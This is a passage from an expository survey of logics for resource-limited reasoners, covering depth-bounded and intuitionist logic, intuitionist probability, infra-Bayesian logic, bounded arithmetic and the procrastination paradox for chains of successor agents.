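If classical logic sets no limit, it is hard to say why an agent should have to reason at depth 2 and not at depth 3. In 2022 the philosopher Jennifer Carr raised a general form of this objection, which Lopez-Wild summarises. Theories of limited reasoners usually make allowances for little memory or slow thinking, but not for bias or unreliable heuristics. All of these are real limitations, and Carr argues that only convention separates the excusable ones from the rest. An ideal theory avoids this problem because it makes no allowances for any of them.

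David Thorstad replied in 2024 that the line can follow the agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay fixed. These include the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs it holds at a given moment. Thorstad accepts that what is rational then varies from one agent to another. Lopez-Wild doesn't, and prefers computability because it sets the same limit for every agent. But the truth-table example shows the drawback of using one limit for all agents.

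Researchers on depth-bounded logic can reply that they don't single out any level. In their theory, classical logic is the limit of the hierarchy, and different agents reason at different levels. Costanza Larese argues that an agent is obliged to draw only the inferences it can feasibly draw. Two agents may then disagree about whether a conclusion follows because they have different resources, not because they use rival logics.

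This deals with how to choose a number but not how to choose what to count. D'Agostino says there may be no single correct measure of depth, only families of measures that depend on the context and may have several dimensions. The example of the digit of π shows why one number isn't enough, since a calculation at depth 0 can take longer than a search at depth 3.

The objection has less force for someone building an agent than it has in epistemology, because the designer isn't trying to find out how much logic rationality demands. They know roughly how fast the machine is and how long it has to answer, and they can set the depth to match, much as a chess program searches as many moves ahead as its clock allows. If depth 1 takes a millisecond and each further level takes 200 times as long as the one before, then depth 2 takes a fifth of a second, depth 3 takes 40 seconds and depth 4 takes more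 than two hours. An agent that has to answer within a minute should stop at depth 3.

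## Intuitionist and constructive logic as the logic of belief

Depth-bounded logics limit how many classical consequences an agent has to draw. Another approach is to replace classical logic. L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century, held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can construct a proof of it. His student Arend Heyting turned this view into a formal logic around 1930. Intuitionist logic looks like a natural choice for a limited agent because it ties truth to what a reasoner can establish.

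### Proofs as programs

Heyting explained each logical word by what counts as a proof:

- **A and B:** a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- **A or B:** a proof of one of them, with a note of which one.
- **If A then B:** a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- **Not A:** a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.
- **For every x, φ(x):** a method that takes any x and produces a proof of φ(x).
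- **There is an x such that φ(x):** a particular x, with a proof of φ(x).

Read constructively, the law of excluded middle is a strong claim. To prove that "every program either halts or runs forever", one would need a method for determining which any given program does. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

Intuitionists don't claim that some statement is neither true nor false, because that claim refutes itself. If "A or not-A" were impossible, then A would be impossible, so not-A would hold, and therefore "A or not-A" would hold. Intuitionist logic thus proves "not not (A or not-A)". It doesn't prove the excluded middle, "A or not-A", because two negations don't cancel out in this logic.

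The law of excluded middle still holds for the parity of any digit of π, because there is a method for finding the digit, even if nobody ever carries it out.

Haskell Curry and William Howard noticed that constructive proofs are programs. A statement corresponds to a type of data, and a proof is a program that produces data of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. Euclid's theorem says that for every number n there is a larger prime. As a program, its proof multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and returns the smallest divisor above 1. For n = 5 it computes 121 and returns 11. The output is always larger than n, because dividing the computed number by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Lean and several other proof checkers are based on this correspondence,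 although Lean also lets its users reason classically.

Heyting's explanations don't single out one logic, because they leave "method" and "proof" undefined. In *A Constructive Interpretation of the Logical Constants*, Ardeshir and Ruitenburg re-examine these explanations and arrive at a weaker system, which they call Basic logic. A designer who wants a constructive logic therefore still has to choose which one.

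### Probability without the excluded middle

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, defines probabilities for any logic that has "and" and "or". The definition has four rules, in which "entails" means "entails in the chosen logic":

- **P0:** If A entails every sentence, Pr(A) = 0.
- **P1:** If A is a logical truth, Pr(A) = 1.
- **P2:** If A entails B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
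- **P3:** Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

With classical logic, these are the usual axioms. To see what changes, let B be not-A. The contradiction "A and not-A" has probability 0 in both logics, so P3 becomes

Pr(A) + Pr(not-A) = Pr(A or not-A)

In classical logic, "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so its probability is 1 and the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. In intuitionist logic it is not a logical truth, so its probability can be lower. An agent may then give A a probability of 0.3 and not-A a probability of 0.2, provided that it gives "A or not-A" a probability of 0.5.

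The familiar addition rule is too weak for intuitionist logic because it covers only sentences that exclude each other. Weatherson's counterexample uses two unrelated sentences, p and q, and assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from "p or q" and 0 to everything else. This assignment obeys P0, P1, P2 and the familiar rule but violates P3, since p and q each have probability 0 while "p or q" has probability 1.

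Weatherson offers the theory to critics of standard probability who want low confidence in both A and not-A when there is little evidence either way. Many of these critics, including the inventors of belief functions, stay certain of the excluded middle, "A or not-A", and drop the rule that confidence in it equals the sum of the confidence in A and in not-A. Weatherson instead keeps the rule and allows confidence in the excluded middle to fall below certainty.

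The urn of red, blue and green balls from the previous section shows a drawback of this. A belief function could give "blue or green" 2/3 while giving "blue" and "green" 0 each. P3 rules this out, because if both have probability 0, so does "blue or green". The intuitionist agent can still give 2/3 to "not red", because a negative statement doesn't need a proof of either colour. It can express what it knows, but it has to distinguish "not red" from "blue or green", which most people would find strange for an urn.

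### A bet that pays only on proof

The case for these probabilities is strongest when bets pay only once somebody knows the answer. Gilbert Harman had pointed out that a bettor cares whether people will discover that A is true, which is not the same as whether A is true. Weatherson illustrates this with bets on who committed a murder. The winning ticket pays $1 plus interest from the day of the bet, so delay doesn't matter. A bettor can still sensibly offer less than 50 cents for a ticket on either answer, because the murderer may never be identified.

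Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone will prove conjecture A, a 20 percent chance that someone will refute it, and a 50 percent chance that nobody will ever do either.

| What happens | Ticket on A pays | Ticket on not-A pays | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone proves A (30%) | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Someone refutes A (20%) | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Neither ever happens (50%) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
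| Average payment | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |

An opponent who knows the usual Dutch book argument buys both tickets from the agent for a total of 50 cents, expecting a certain $1, but collects only half the time and breaks even on average. An agent that pays 50 cents for each ticket gets its dollar back if someone answers the question and loses it otherwise, so it can never come out ahead. The intuitionist rules still allow those prices, because every classically coherent assignment satisfies them. Such an assignment would suit an agent that was sure the question would eventually be answered.

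Weatherson proves a Dutch book theorem for this kind of bet. An agent's degrees of belief obey the four rules for intuitionist logic if and only if the agent never values one bundle of tickets above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much at every stage of inquiry. P3, for example, follows because tickets on A and on B together pay the same as tickets on "A or B" and on "A and B". Each bundle pays $2 once both A and B are known, $1 if only one is, and nothing before that. The proof assumes that the agent values a bundle at the sum of its tickets' prices, which Weatherson admits is unrealistic.

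The theorem also relies on the rule that a ticket on "A or B" pays only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B does. Jaffray's version of the argument, which supports belief functions, has no such rule, so someone who learns that the ball isn't red can collect on "blue or green" without knowing which it is. The choice between the two theories therefore depends on how the bookmaker settles bets on "A or B".

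None of this helps Savage's bettor, because the true value of a digit of π is also a theorem of intuitionist arithmetic. If "entails" covers what follows from the axioms of arithmetic, P1 still requires certainty about that value. Intuitionist probability allows for questions nobody will ever answer, but not for consequences the agent hasn't yet worked out. Weatherson assumes that bettors and bookmakers are logically proficient, an assumption that a theory of logical uncertainty has to drop.

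These bets also rest on a model of inquiry in which whatever is known at one stage stays known at every later one. This is too simple for many agents, because real agents make mistakes and retract earlier conclusions. *Constructive agents* (2018) explores how intuitionist ideas fit with belief revision and defines new logics, which leave several problems open.

### An agent that is unsure which logic is correct

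An agent might be unsure whether classical or intuitionist logic is correct. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, call this "logical uncertainty" and treat it like doubt between two scientific theories. The agent has one set of probabilities in case classical logic is correct and another in case intuitionist logic is, and averages the two sets, weighting each by its confidence in the corresponding logic.

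Averaging preserves P0 to P3 for intuitionist logic, because every intuitionist entailment is also a classical one. So an agent with any doubt about classical logic should have probabilities that obey the intuitionist rules. Its confidence in classical logic constrains these probabilities further. For example, if it is 95 percent sure of classical logic, it must give "A or not-A" a probability of at least 0.95.

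Jehle and Weatherson apply this to a dispute about perception. Some philosophers hold that seeing what looks like rain can justify believing that it is raining, without prior evidence that one's eyes are reliable. The observer could then infer "if it looks like rain, it is raining". But under classical probability, learning that it looks like rain can never make this conditional more likely, because the conditional is true whenever it doesn't look like rain, and the observation rules out those cases.

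Intuitionist probability allows the conditional "if it looks like rain, it is raining" to become more probable when the agent sees what looks like rain. In their model, the agent starts at a stage where it hasn't looked. It might then reach a stage where it looks like rain and is raining, or one where it looks like rain and isn't. The conditional doesn't hold at the starting stage because the second outcome is still possible. Suppose the starting stage has weight 0.9, the rainy stage 0.1 and the misleading stage 0. The conditional then has probability 0.1, which rises to 1 when the agent sees what looks like rain. Oddly, the misleading stage keeps the conditional from holding at the start even though that stage has no weight.

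Even slight doubt about classical logic can produce a smaller version of this effect. For example, an agent might be 95 percent sure of classical logic and use the intuitionist model above in case it is wrong. Assuming classical logic, the agent gives a 20 percent chance that it will look like rain and treats appearances as 99.9 percent reliable. When it sees what looks like rain, its confidence in the conditional rises from about 95.5 to 99.9 percent. If it treated appearances as only 90 percent reliable in the classical case, its confidence would fall from about 94 to 90 percent. Jehle and Weatherson prove that, at every level of doubt, some assignment of probabilities produces the effect, but a doubtful agent may not have those probabilities.

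### Should a mind's logic have computational meaning?

In 2014, after organising a small workshop in Tel Aviv on assigning probabilities to logical sentences, Eli Sennesh argued that logics used to build minds should have computational meaning. Sennesh objected to treating mathematical truth as separate from what any reasoner can compute, and wanted to base an agent's beliefs on the correspondence between proofs and programs.

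In Sennesh's sketch, degrees of belief attach to claims of the form "program a proves statement A". An unproved hypothesis is a gap in the program. Its probability comes from the total weight of the programs that could fill the gap, with more weight on shorter ones. Evidence can then change that probability. To learn a general law from examples, the agent would have to find a program that proves every instance. Sennesh thought this explained why Gaifman's condition is so hard to satisfy.

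A reader objected that the rules of probability would still require certainty about every digit of π. Sennesh answered that the agent should assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations rather than to sentences. It would start by giving each possible digit a probability of one in ten and revise this as the computation proceeds. That is a reasonable aim, but Sennesh left the details for later. Another reader asked why a value of 0.9999999 would make a statement safe to rely on, for instance as a new axiom. The sketch does not guarantee that it would, and the existence of many short candidate proofs is not obviously evidence that one of them works.

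Sennesh chose classical logic for this scheme to keep the ordinary probability axioms. With intuitionist logic, Sennesh wrote, an agent could believe only what it could prove by computation, and would find it no easier to trust itself. Classical proofs can have computational meaning too, if programs are allowed to backtrack. A program for "A or not-A" starts by answering "not A". If anyone refutes this with a proof of A, the program goes back to where it answered and uses that proof to answer "A" instead. Because the program always starts with "not A", its first answer carries no information about A. So wanting computational meaning doesn't by itself favour intuitionist logic, and the choice depends on whether the agent needs answers it can act on.

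Rosko's more recent *Radical Intuitionistic Rundumschlag* applies a similar demand to AI alignment. Let V(s, a) mean that action a is good in situation s. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- For every situation s there is an action a such that V(s, a).
- There is a policy f such that, for every situation s, V(s, f(s)).

Rosko argues that alignment is usually stated as the claim that a good action exists in every situation, but that people want a policy that finds it, together with evidence that the policy works. Suppose an agent sees the text of a program and must press the left button if the program eventually halts and the right button if it never does. In classical logic, one of the two buttons is correct for each program, but no agent that is itself a program can press the correct one every time.

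Rosko holds that constructive logic blocks the step from the claim that good actions exist to the claim that a policy finds them until someone supplies the policy. On Heyting's reading, the difficulty is already in proving the first claim, because a proof of it would be a method for finding good actions. Either way, a proof that shows only that good actions exist is much less useful to a designer than a way to find them.

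A reader took this for an argument from Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The standard reply is that designers need to verify only the systems they build. Rosko answered that the difficulty remains for a single system, since someone has to justify a claim about everything it might encounter. Restricting the situations makes a proof easier, but then someone has to show that the restriction still matches the real world. This is a serious problem, but changing the logic doesn't solve it. An intuitionist proof about a badly chosen set of situations is no more useful than a classical one. Rosko also accepts classical reasoning for writing specifications, but wants constructive evidence, such as error bounds and proofs that a computation ends, when a program runs.

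In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes a constructive rule for what AI systems say in public. In high-stakes matters, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can give a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". Better design can't remove the need for this third answer, because a system that always answered yes or no with a sound certificate would be a method for deciding the question, and for some questions no such method exists.

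Jülich lets probabilities contribute to a certificate but not replace one. That rule may suit public statements, but it doesn't tell an agent how to act. "Undetermined" is the right status for an uncomputed digit of π, but an agent offered a bet on that digit still needs to give each possible value a probability of one in ten.

### What a limited reasoner saves

Testing whether a propositional formula is a theorem is at least as hard in intuitionist logic as in classical logic, even though intuitionist logic accepts fewer arguments. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that a propositional formula is a classical theorem exactly when its double negation is an intuitionist one. Any fast test for intuitionist theorems would therefore give a fast test for classical ones, since one could add two negations to the formula and run the same test.

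In 1979 Richard Statman showed that deciding whether a propositional formula is an intuitionist theorem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The classical version of the problem is also in this class, so it is no harder. One row of a truth table is enough to show that a formula is not a classical theorem, but showing that it is not an intuitionist theorem may require a tree of stages of inquiry, and for some formulas the smallest such tree is exponentially large. Limits on depth can make reasoning tractable in either logic, but the saving then comes from the limit rather than the logic.

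A limited agent also doesn't lose useful results by reasoning classically. Many of the statements it cares about have the form "for every input there is an output with a property that a finite calculation can check". "This program halts on every input" is one, since for each input there is a number of steps after which the program stops. Peano arithmetic and its intuitionist counterpart, Heyting arithmetic, prove exactly the same statements of this form. Harvey Friedman gave a short proof of this in 1978.

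1. A translation due to Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen turns the classical proof into an intuitionist proof of "not not F".
2. "Not" means "implies a contradiction". So the result is "if (if F then contradiction), then contradiction".
3. Replace "contradiction" by F throughout the proof. With a small adjustment to the simplest sentences, every step remains valid. The conclusion becomes "if (if F then F), then F".
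4. "If F then F" is trivially true, so F follows.

Friedman proved a similar result for set theory. The two logics do differ on statements whose outputs nobody can check, such as "for every program there is a correct answer to whether it halts".

If every situation has a good action and a finite calculation can check whether an action is good, the agent can find one by testing the possible actions in turn, though the search may take too long. This doesn't work in the example with two buttons, because no finite test confirms that a program will never halt. Rosko's distinction between the two claims therefore matters when "good" depends on an unlimited future, or on values that nobody knows how to check.

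Constructive logic doesn't address that problem either. An intuitionist accepts that every 200-digit number is prime or composite, because one can try every possible factor up to its square root, even though this can take up to 10^100 divisions. A constructive proof only has to provide a method that eventually finishes, but a limited agent needs one that finishes in time. The proof may contain a better method than blind search, which is a good practical reason to want constructive proofs of particular results, but not a reason to make all the agent's beliefs follow intuitionist logic.

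### Infra-Bayesian logic

Kosoy has proposed a logic, neither classical nor intuitionist, whose statements are the beliefs of an infra-Bayesian agent. Each belief is a convex set of probability distributions. "A and B" is the intersection of the two sets. "A or B" is their convex hull, which contains every distribution in either set and every mixture of them. A entails B if A is a subset of B.

The propositional version has no negation or implication. A coin example shows why they don't fit. Let H be "heads is certain", T be "tails is certain" and F be "the coin is fair", each a set containing one distribution. "H or T" contains every mixture of the two, including the fair coin, so "F and (H or T)" is F. But "F and H" and "F and T" are both contradictions, so "(F and H) or (F and T)" is also a contradiction, although classical and intuitionist logic both treat it as equivalent to "F and (H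 or T)".

In those logics, "not F" is the weakest statement that excludes F. Here H and T each exclude F, but "H or T" does not, so there is no weakest statement that excludes F. The detailed theory uses slightly larger sets, which also contain every weighting obtained by lowering some of the probabilities, but the law that fails for the coin still fails there.

Kosoy wanted to combine symbolic reasoning with learning. An agent could describe possible environments in this language and give shorter descriptions more weight. The result would be an infra-Bayesian version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weights all computable environments by simplicity.

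In *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), researchers in the SERI MATS training programme tried to complete the theory. In one example, a system switches between two states at every step, except that it fails to switch with an unknown probability of at most 1/3. The language can describe this by using "or" to join a switch with probability 1 and a switch with probability 2/3. If the starting state is known, the probability of each state lies in an interval of width 1/3 after one step, 5/9 after two, and about 0.98 after ten.

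The attempt succeeded for statements about finite sets of objects, which is enough for examples like this. It failed for the higher-order version, in which statements can be about other statements. The researchers required every operation to be continuous, so that a small change in the beliefs it combines makes only a small change in the result. "And" is not continuous. If one belief is that some quantity is exactly 0.49 and another is that it is exactly 0.51, the two contradict each other. They still do as both numbers move closer to 0.5, but they agree when both reach 0.5. "For every" is not continuous either, nor is the operation that carries a statement about one quantity over to another that determines it.

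Finite sets avoid the problem, because two slightly different beliefs about finitely many outcomes overlap almost completely once the sets include the lowered weightings. But even two outcomes allow infinitely many possible beliefs, so the theory has to deal with infinite sets again once statements can be about beliefs.

The researchers tried several repairs:

- They allowed discontinuous operations. Carrying a statement over in two steps could then give a different result from doing it in one. In their example, one route leads to "x is at most 1/3" and the other to "x is at most 2/3".
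- They blurred the sets, so that a belief in one value also gives some weight to nearby values. This made "and" continuous. But they also needed operations that never increase the distance between beliefs, and "and" could increase it from 1/2 to at least 2/3.
- They allowed operations to increase distances by a limited factor. Repeating such operations can exceed any limit, and carrying statements over in two steps again gave a different result from one.

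They could not tell whether these failures were technical or a sign of something deeper. Kosoy has noted that a different family of sets makes "and" continuous. She has also conjectured, with only a partial argument, that for another, narrower family, checking whether propositional statements are consistent takes only polynomial time. That would help a limited reasoner, since the same problem in classical logic is NP-hard.

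Kosoy's later papers have concentrated on learning, including two announced in 2025. One, written with Appel, contains the regret bounds described earlier for agents with convex sets of models. The other, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies learners that can give several possible answers at once, and appears in the program of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. Both papers develop the idea of a hypothesis that leaves some things open, and neither requires the higher-order logic.

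## Finitism and goals that refer to infinity

An intuitionist accepts any construction that would eventually finish, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended intuitionism by arguing that people learn mathematical language by carrying out constructions. He worried that this argument would also rule out some constructions that intuitionists accept, because nobody learns from a construction that no one can carry out. If only constructions that people can carry out in practice count, the argument leads to some form of finitism.

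### How much arithmetic a finitist accepts

Finitists disagree about how large a calculation can get before it stops making sense. One way to compare their positions is to ask which operations always give a result.

| Arithmetic | Every n has | Beyond its reach, for every n |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive recursive arithmetic | a tower of n tens (10^10^…^10) | Ackermann's function, which outgrows all such towers |
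| Elementary function arithmetic | a power 10^n | a tower of n tens |
| Bounded arithmetic | a square n² | a power 10^n |
| Ultrafinitism | no agreed list | possibly even n + 1 |

Primitive recursive arithmetic, which Thoralf Skolem published in 1923, allows any calculation built from loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start. It has no unbounded quantifiers, so the formula x + y = y + x means only that the equation holds for any numbers we substitute for x and y. Many philosophers equate this system with the finitism of David Hilbert, who hoped to prove the rest of mathematics consistent using such elementary methods.

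The loops always end, but they can take absurdly long. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, recall that Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator, gave 67^(257^729) in 1935 as an example of an expression with no concrete meaning for human calculation. The number has about 10^1757 digits.

Ultrafinitists, or strict finitists, doubt that such numbers exist. Harvey Friedman once asked the ultrafinitist Alexander Yessenin-Volpin whether 2^1 was real, then 2^2, then 2^3, and so on. Yessenin-Volpin said yes each time but took longer over each answer, so he would never have reached 2^100.

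Dummett thought this position was incoherent. Zero is small enough to write down, and if n is small enough, n + 1 seems to be too. It follows that every number is small enough, which the ultrafinitist denies. *Feasible constructivism* (Gorbow and Linnebo, 2026) adds that any fixed limit depends on what kind of creature is counting. That matters less to a designer, who knows how much memory the machine has. But an agent whose arithmetic has a largest number would have to check every sum for overflow, and a memory upgrade would change the arithmetic.

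Gorbow and Linnebo prefer a limit that grows with the problem. In their view, which they call feasibilism, a construction is acceptable if a program can carry it out in polynomial time. Adding 1 is then always possible, so there is no largest number. They make this precise with a theory that Samuel Buss introduced in the 1980s.

### Theorems that come with fast programs

Buss's theory, S¹₂, belongs to bounded arithmetic, a family of theories that restrict proof by induction. In Peano arithmetic, one can prove that every number has a property by showing that 0 has it and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. In S¹₂, the second step is instead to show that x has the property whenever half of x, rounded down, does. Halving removes the last binary digit, so it takes only 20 steps to get from 0 to one million.

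The rule is also limited to properties of the form "there is a y, not much longer than x, that passes a quick check". "Not much longer" means the number of digits in y is at most polynomial in the number in x. An example is "x has a factor other than 1 and itself".

The claim that every x leaves some remainder when divided by 7 illustrates the effect of the change in induction. A proof by ordinary induction corresponds to a program that counts up to x while tracking the remainder, which returns to 0 after each 6. For a 100-digit number, this takes about 10^100 steps. A proof by halving uses the fact that if half of x, rounded down, leaves remainder r, then x leaves the same remainder as 2r or 2r + 1. Its program reads the binary digits of x from left to right and takes at most 333 steps for a 100-digit number.

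Buss proved that this works in general. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) states the theorem as follows: if S¹₂ proves "for every x there is a y such that φ(x, y)", where φ has the restricted form, then some polynomial-time program finds a suitable y for every x. The converse also holds, because S¹₂ can define every polynomial-time function and prove that it always has a value. Together, these results show that the functions S¹₂ can define in this way are exactly those that a program can compute in polynomial time, as Buss states in *Bounded Arithmetic I*.

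This makes S¹₂ a candidate logic for a limited agent. A constructive proof that every situation has a good action gives a method that eventually finds one. If S¹₂ proves the same statement, and a quick check can recognise a good action, the method runs in polynomial time.

However, S¹₂ probably can't prove some very simple facts, such as that every number above 1 has a prime factor. Fast tests for primality exist, so if S¹₂ proved this claim, with "prime" defined by such a test, the proof would yield a fast way to factor numbers. Nobody knows one for ordinary computers, and the security of RSA cryptography depends on there being none. *A survey of computability logic* (2016) argues more generally that bounded arithmetic achieves its link to computation by being deductively weak. An agent may well benefit from knowing that a number has a prime factor before it has any way to find one. So S¹₂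 seems better suited to checking plans that the agent has to carry out than to governing all its beliefs.

Because S¹₂ uses classical logic, the theorem needs its restriction on φ. By the excluded middle, S¹₂ proves that for every propositional formula there is a y that is 1 if some row of the formula's truth table makes it true, and 0 otherwise. No one knows a fast way to compute this y. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the condition on y doesn't have the restricted form. Buss (1985), in *The Polynomial Hierarchy and Intuitionistic Bounded Arithmetic*, shows that with intuitionist logic the result covers all definable functions, whatever the form of their definitions. Here, unlike in the previous section's cases, replacing classical logic gives a limited agent something extra.

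Polynomial time is only a rough measure of what is practical. A laptop can compute the millionth Fibonacci number, which has about 209,000 digits, in a moment. But S¹₂ can't prove that every n has an nth Fibonacci number, because that number's length grows exponentially with the length of n. Conversely, a running time that grows with the hundredth power of the input's length is polynomial but useless. Ladha and colleagues reply that such large exponents rarely occur in problems people care about, and that exponents tend to fall once someone finds a polynomial method. For linear programming, a standard optimisation problem, the exponent fell from 4 to about 2.4. They concede that feasibility has no single meaning, as some researchers work on problems where even reading the whole input takes too long.

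S¹₂ does not remove logical uncertainty either. It proves or refutes every claim about a particular digit of π, just as Peano arithmetic does, so a coherent agent would still have to know the digit. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of S¹₂, and the proof that coherent probabilities are uncomputable applies to it too. Buss's theorem limits the running time of the programs that proofs contain, but not the time it takes to find the proofs.

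### Systems that prove their own consistency

By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The logician Dan Willard spent years studying how much arithmetic is enough. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, starts from the idea of adding an axiom that amounts to "no one can prove 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". Adding this axiom makes most consistent systems inconsistent, but Willard found weak systems that remain consistent with it.

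These systems can state that x + y = z or that x × y = z, but they don't assume that every pair of numbers has a sum and a product. How much they have to give up depends on which proofs the consistency claim covers:

- Some systems that assume every pair of numbers has a sum, but not a product, can prove themselves consistent for tableau proofs. These break a sentence into parts until every branch contains a contradiction, and they can't use earlier theorems as stepping stones.
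- Some systems that don't even assume that every number has a successor can prove themselves consistent for ordinary proofs.

Known results leave little room to do better. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others shows that natural systems that assume every number has a successor can't prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. Willard showed that natural systems that also assume any two numbers have a sum and a product can't prove their own consistency even for tableau proofs.

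The loss is fairly small, because many of Willard's systems still prove every theorem of Peano arithmetic of the form "every number passes this finite check", once the theorem is rewritten without assuming that sums and products exist. The gain is also small, because even an inconsistent system can contain an axiom asserting its own consistency. The axiom is therefore no evidence of consistency, which has to come from outside the system. Willard compares the axiom to an instinctive faith and says that it falls short of a full proof. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives another example.

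A logical inductor becomes confident in Peano arithmetic without giving up any of it. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor's day-n price for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. This holds for any computable function f, even one that grows as fast as a tower of n tens. The same is true of stronger theories, such as standard set theory, if they are consistent.

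This is unimpressive on its own, because a program that treated every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would do as well. But if a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, the market's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches $1, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found. The price of "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any length" stays below $1. An agent loses little by this, since it will never read a proof of unlimited length.

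### The button that nobody presses

An agent's beliefs can stop short of infinity at little cost, but its goals may not be able to. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, describes a problem for agents that trust their successors. Suppose an agent hands over to a new agent every day, forever. They all want somebody to press a button on some day, and they don't care which. Each agent waits if it can prove that waiting is good enough, and otherwise presses. On day 1, the agent reasons as follows:

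1. My successor will do only what it has proved will lead to somebody pressing the button.
2. I trust my successor's proofs.
3. So if I wait, somebody will press the button.
4. Waiting is therefore good enough.

Every later agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

Löb's theorem normally blocks step 2, because an agent can't prove that its own system is trustworthy in general. Researchers at MIRI had avoided this with an endless series of different theories, each of which proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that all the theories in such a series can be consistent, but that they are true only under unintended interpretations with extra "numbers". In the story, the theories prove that somebody presses the button, but that can happen only on a "day" that comes after day 1, day 2, day 3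 and every other ordinary day.

One reader of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared the mistake to a recursion with no base case. If the chain of agents has to end, the last agent can't pass the job on, so some agent presses the button. The same happens if each agent must use a weaker system than the one before and the systems can't keep getting weaker forever. Weakening successors is therefore useful here, though it looked like a defect when the aim was a long line of trusted agents.

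*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs a series of theories that are true of the natural numbers, provided standard set theory is consistent. Theory number n consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom: "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then theory number n + 1 is consistent". Each theory can prove that the next is consistent, because checking whether n encodes such a proof is a finite calculation. No theory in the series can prove that all of them are consistent.

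For some goals, it is enough to know that a successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the goal is "never destroy the world", and the successor has proved that its plan achieves this. If the plan did destroy the world one day, a finite calculation would show it, so the successor's theory would also prove it and contradict itself. A consistent successor therefore can't be wrong about such a plan. Consistency is not enough if the goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. No finite calculation shows that nobody ever will, so a consistent theory can prove that somebody will even if nobody does. Fallenstein's method works for goals that require something to be true at every future time, but not for goals that require something to happen at some future time, although both refer to infinity. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of the problem of trusting successors, reports that an earlier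 design procrastinates forever and that a version based on consistency doesn't.

Replacing proofs with probabilities lets agents avoid Löb's theorem, but it doesn't solve this problem. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives each agent an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which reports the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent has to press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may press it or not.

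Suppose the oracle gives a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent will press. The probability for agent 6 or later must then also be below 1, so agent 5 has to press, which makes the original probability 1. So for every agent, the oracle must report that that agent or a later one is certain to press. But the rules don't make any particular agent press, so the oracle can consistently report that each agent is certain to wait. These probabilities resemble de Finetti's lottery, in which some number is sure to win but each particular number has no chance of winning.

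Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals on which late actions have little effect. For example, pressing the button might be worth $1 on the first day and lose 1 percent of its value each day after. Waiting would then cost money, and after 1,000 days pressing the button would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The post reports the hope that agents with such goals would provably choose well, but gives no proof.

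The restriction also excludes some goals that people seem to have. A commenter asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. If late events hardly matter, some finite length of time must be enough, and a slower discount only makes that time longer.

The commenters also discussed why the paradox is a problem. One explanation was that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that doesn't account for this leaves out part of how people reason. One commenter still found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many ways of reasoning fail in them.

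### Should an agent have unbounded goals?

Demski and Kosoy discussed the button in their 2021 exchange about logic and rationality. Demski thought that wanting somebody to press a button at some point was neither complicated nor unrealistic. He asked whether an agent can sensibly pursue a goal whose achievement is only computable in the limit. This means that a program can keep guessing whether the agent achieves the goal, and its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody may be able to tell when they have settled. For the button, the program guesses "no" until somebody presses it and "yes" from then on. (The goal that somebody press the button on infinitely many days would generally be out of reach even for this kind of guessing.)

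Kosoy leaned towards finitism or constructivism and was sceptical of utility functions with unbounded quantifiers. She didn't argue for this at length, but there is an obvious reason to avoid such functions in a theory based on learning. An agent with no deadline for the press hasn't failed even after waiting a million days, so it never learns from experience that it should stop waiting. If the value of a press falls every day, the agent can measure how much it loses by waiting.

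Demski replied that a logical inductor offers a way to think about the button. His agent uses one to estimate its expected utility given each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. He sketched an argument that this agent eventually presses:

1. Suppose the agent never presses. Then "nobody ever presses the button" is true, so a sound stream of theorems never refutes it, and its price stays above some minimum, say 1 cent.
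2. The chance that somebody presses, given that the agent waits today, therefore stays at or below about 99 percent.
3. The chance that somebody presses, given that the agent presses today, should approach 100 percent.
4. So pressing eventually looks better than waiting, and the agent presses, which contradicts the assumption.

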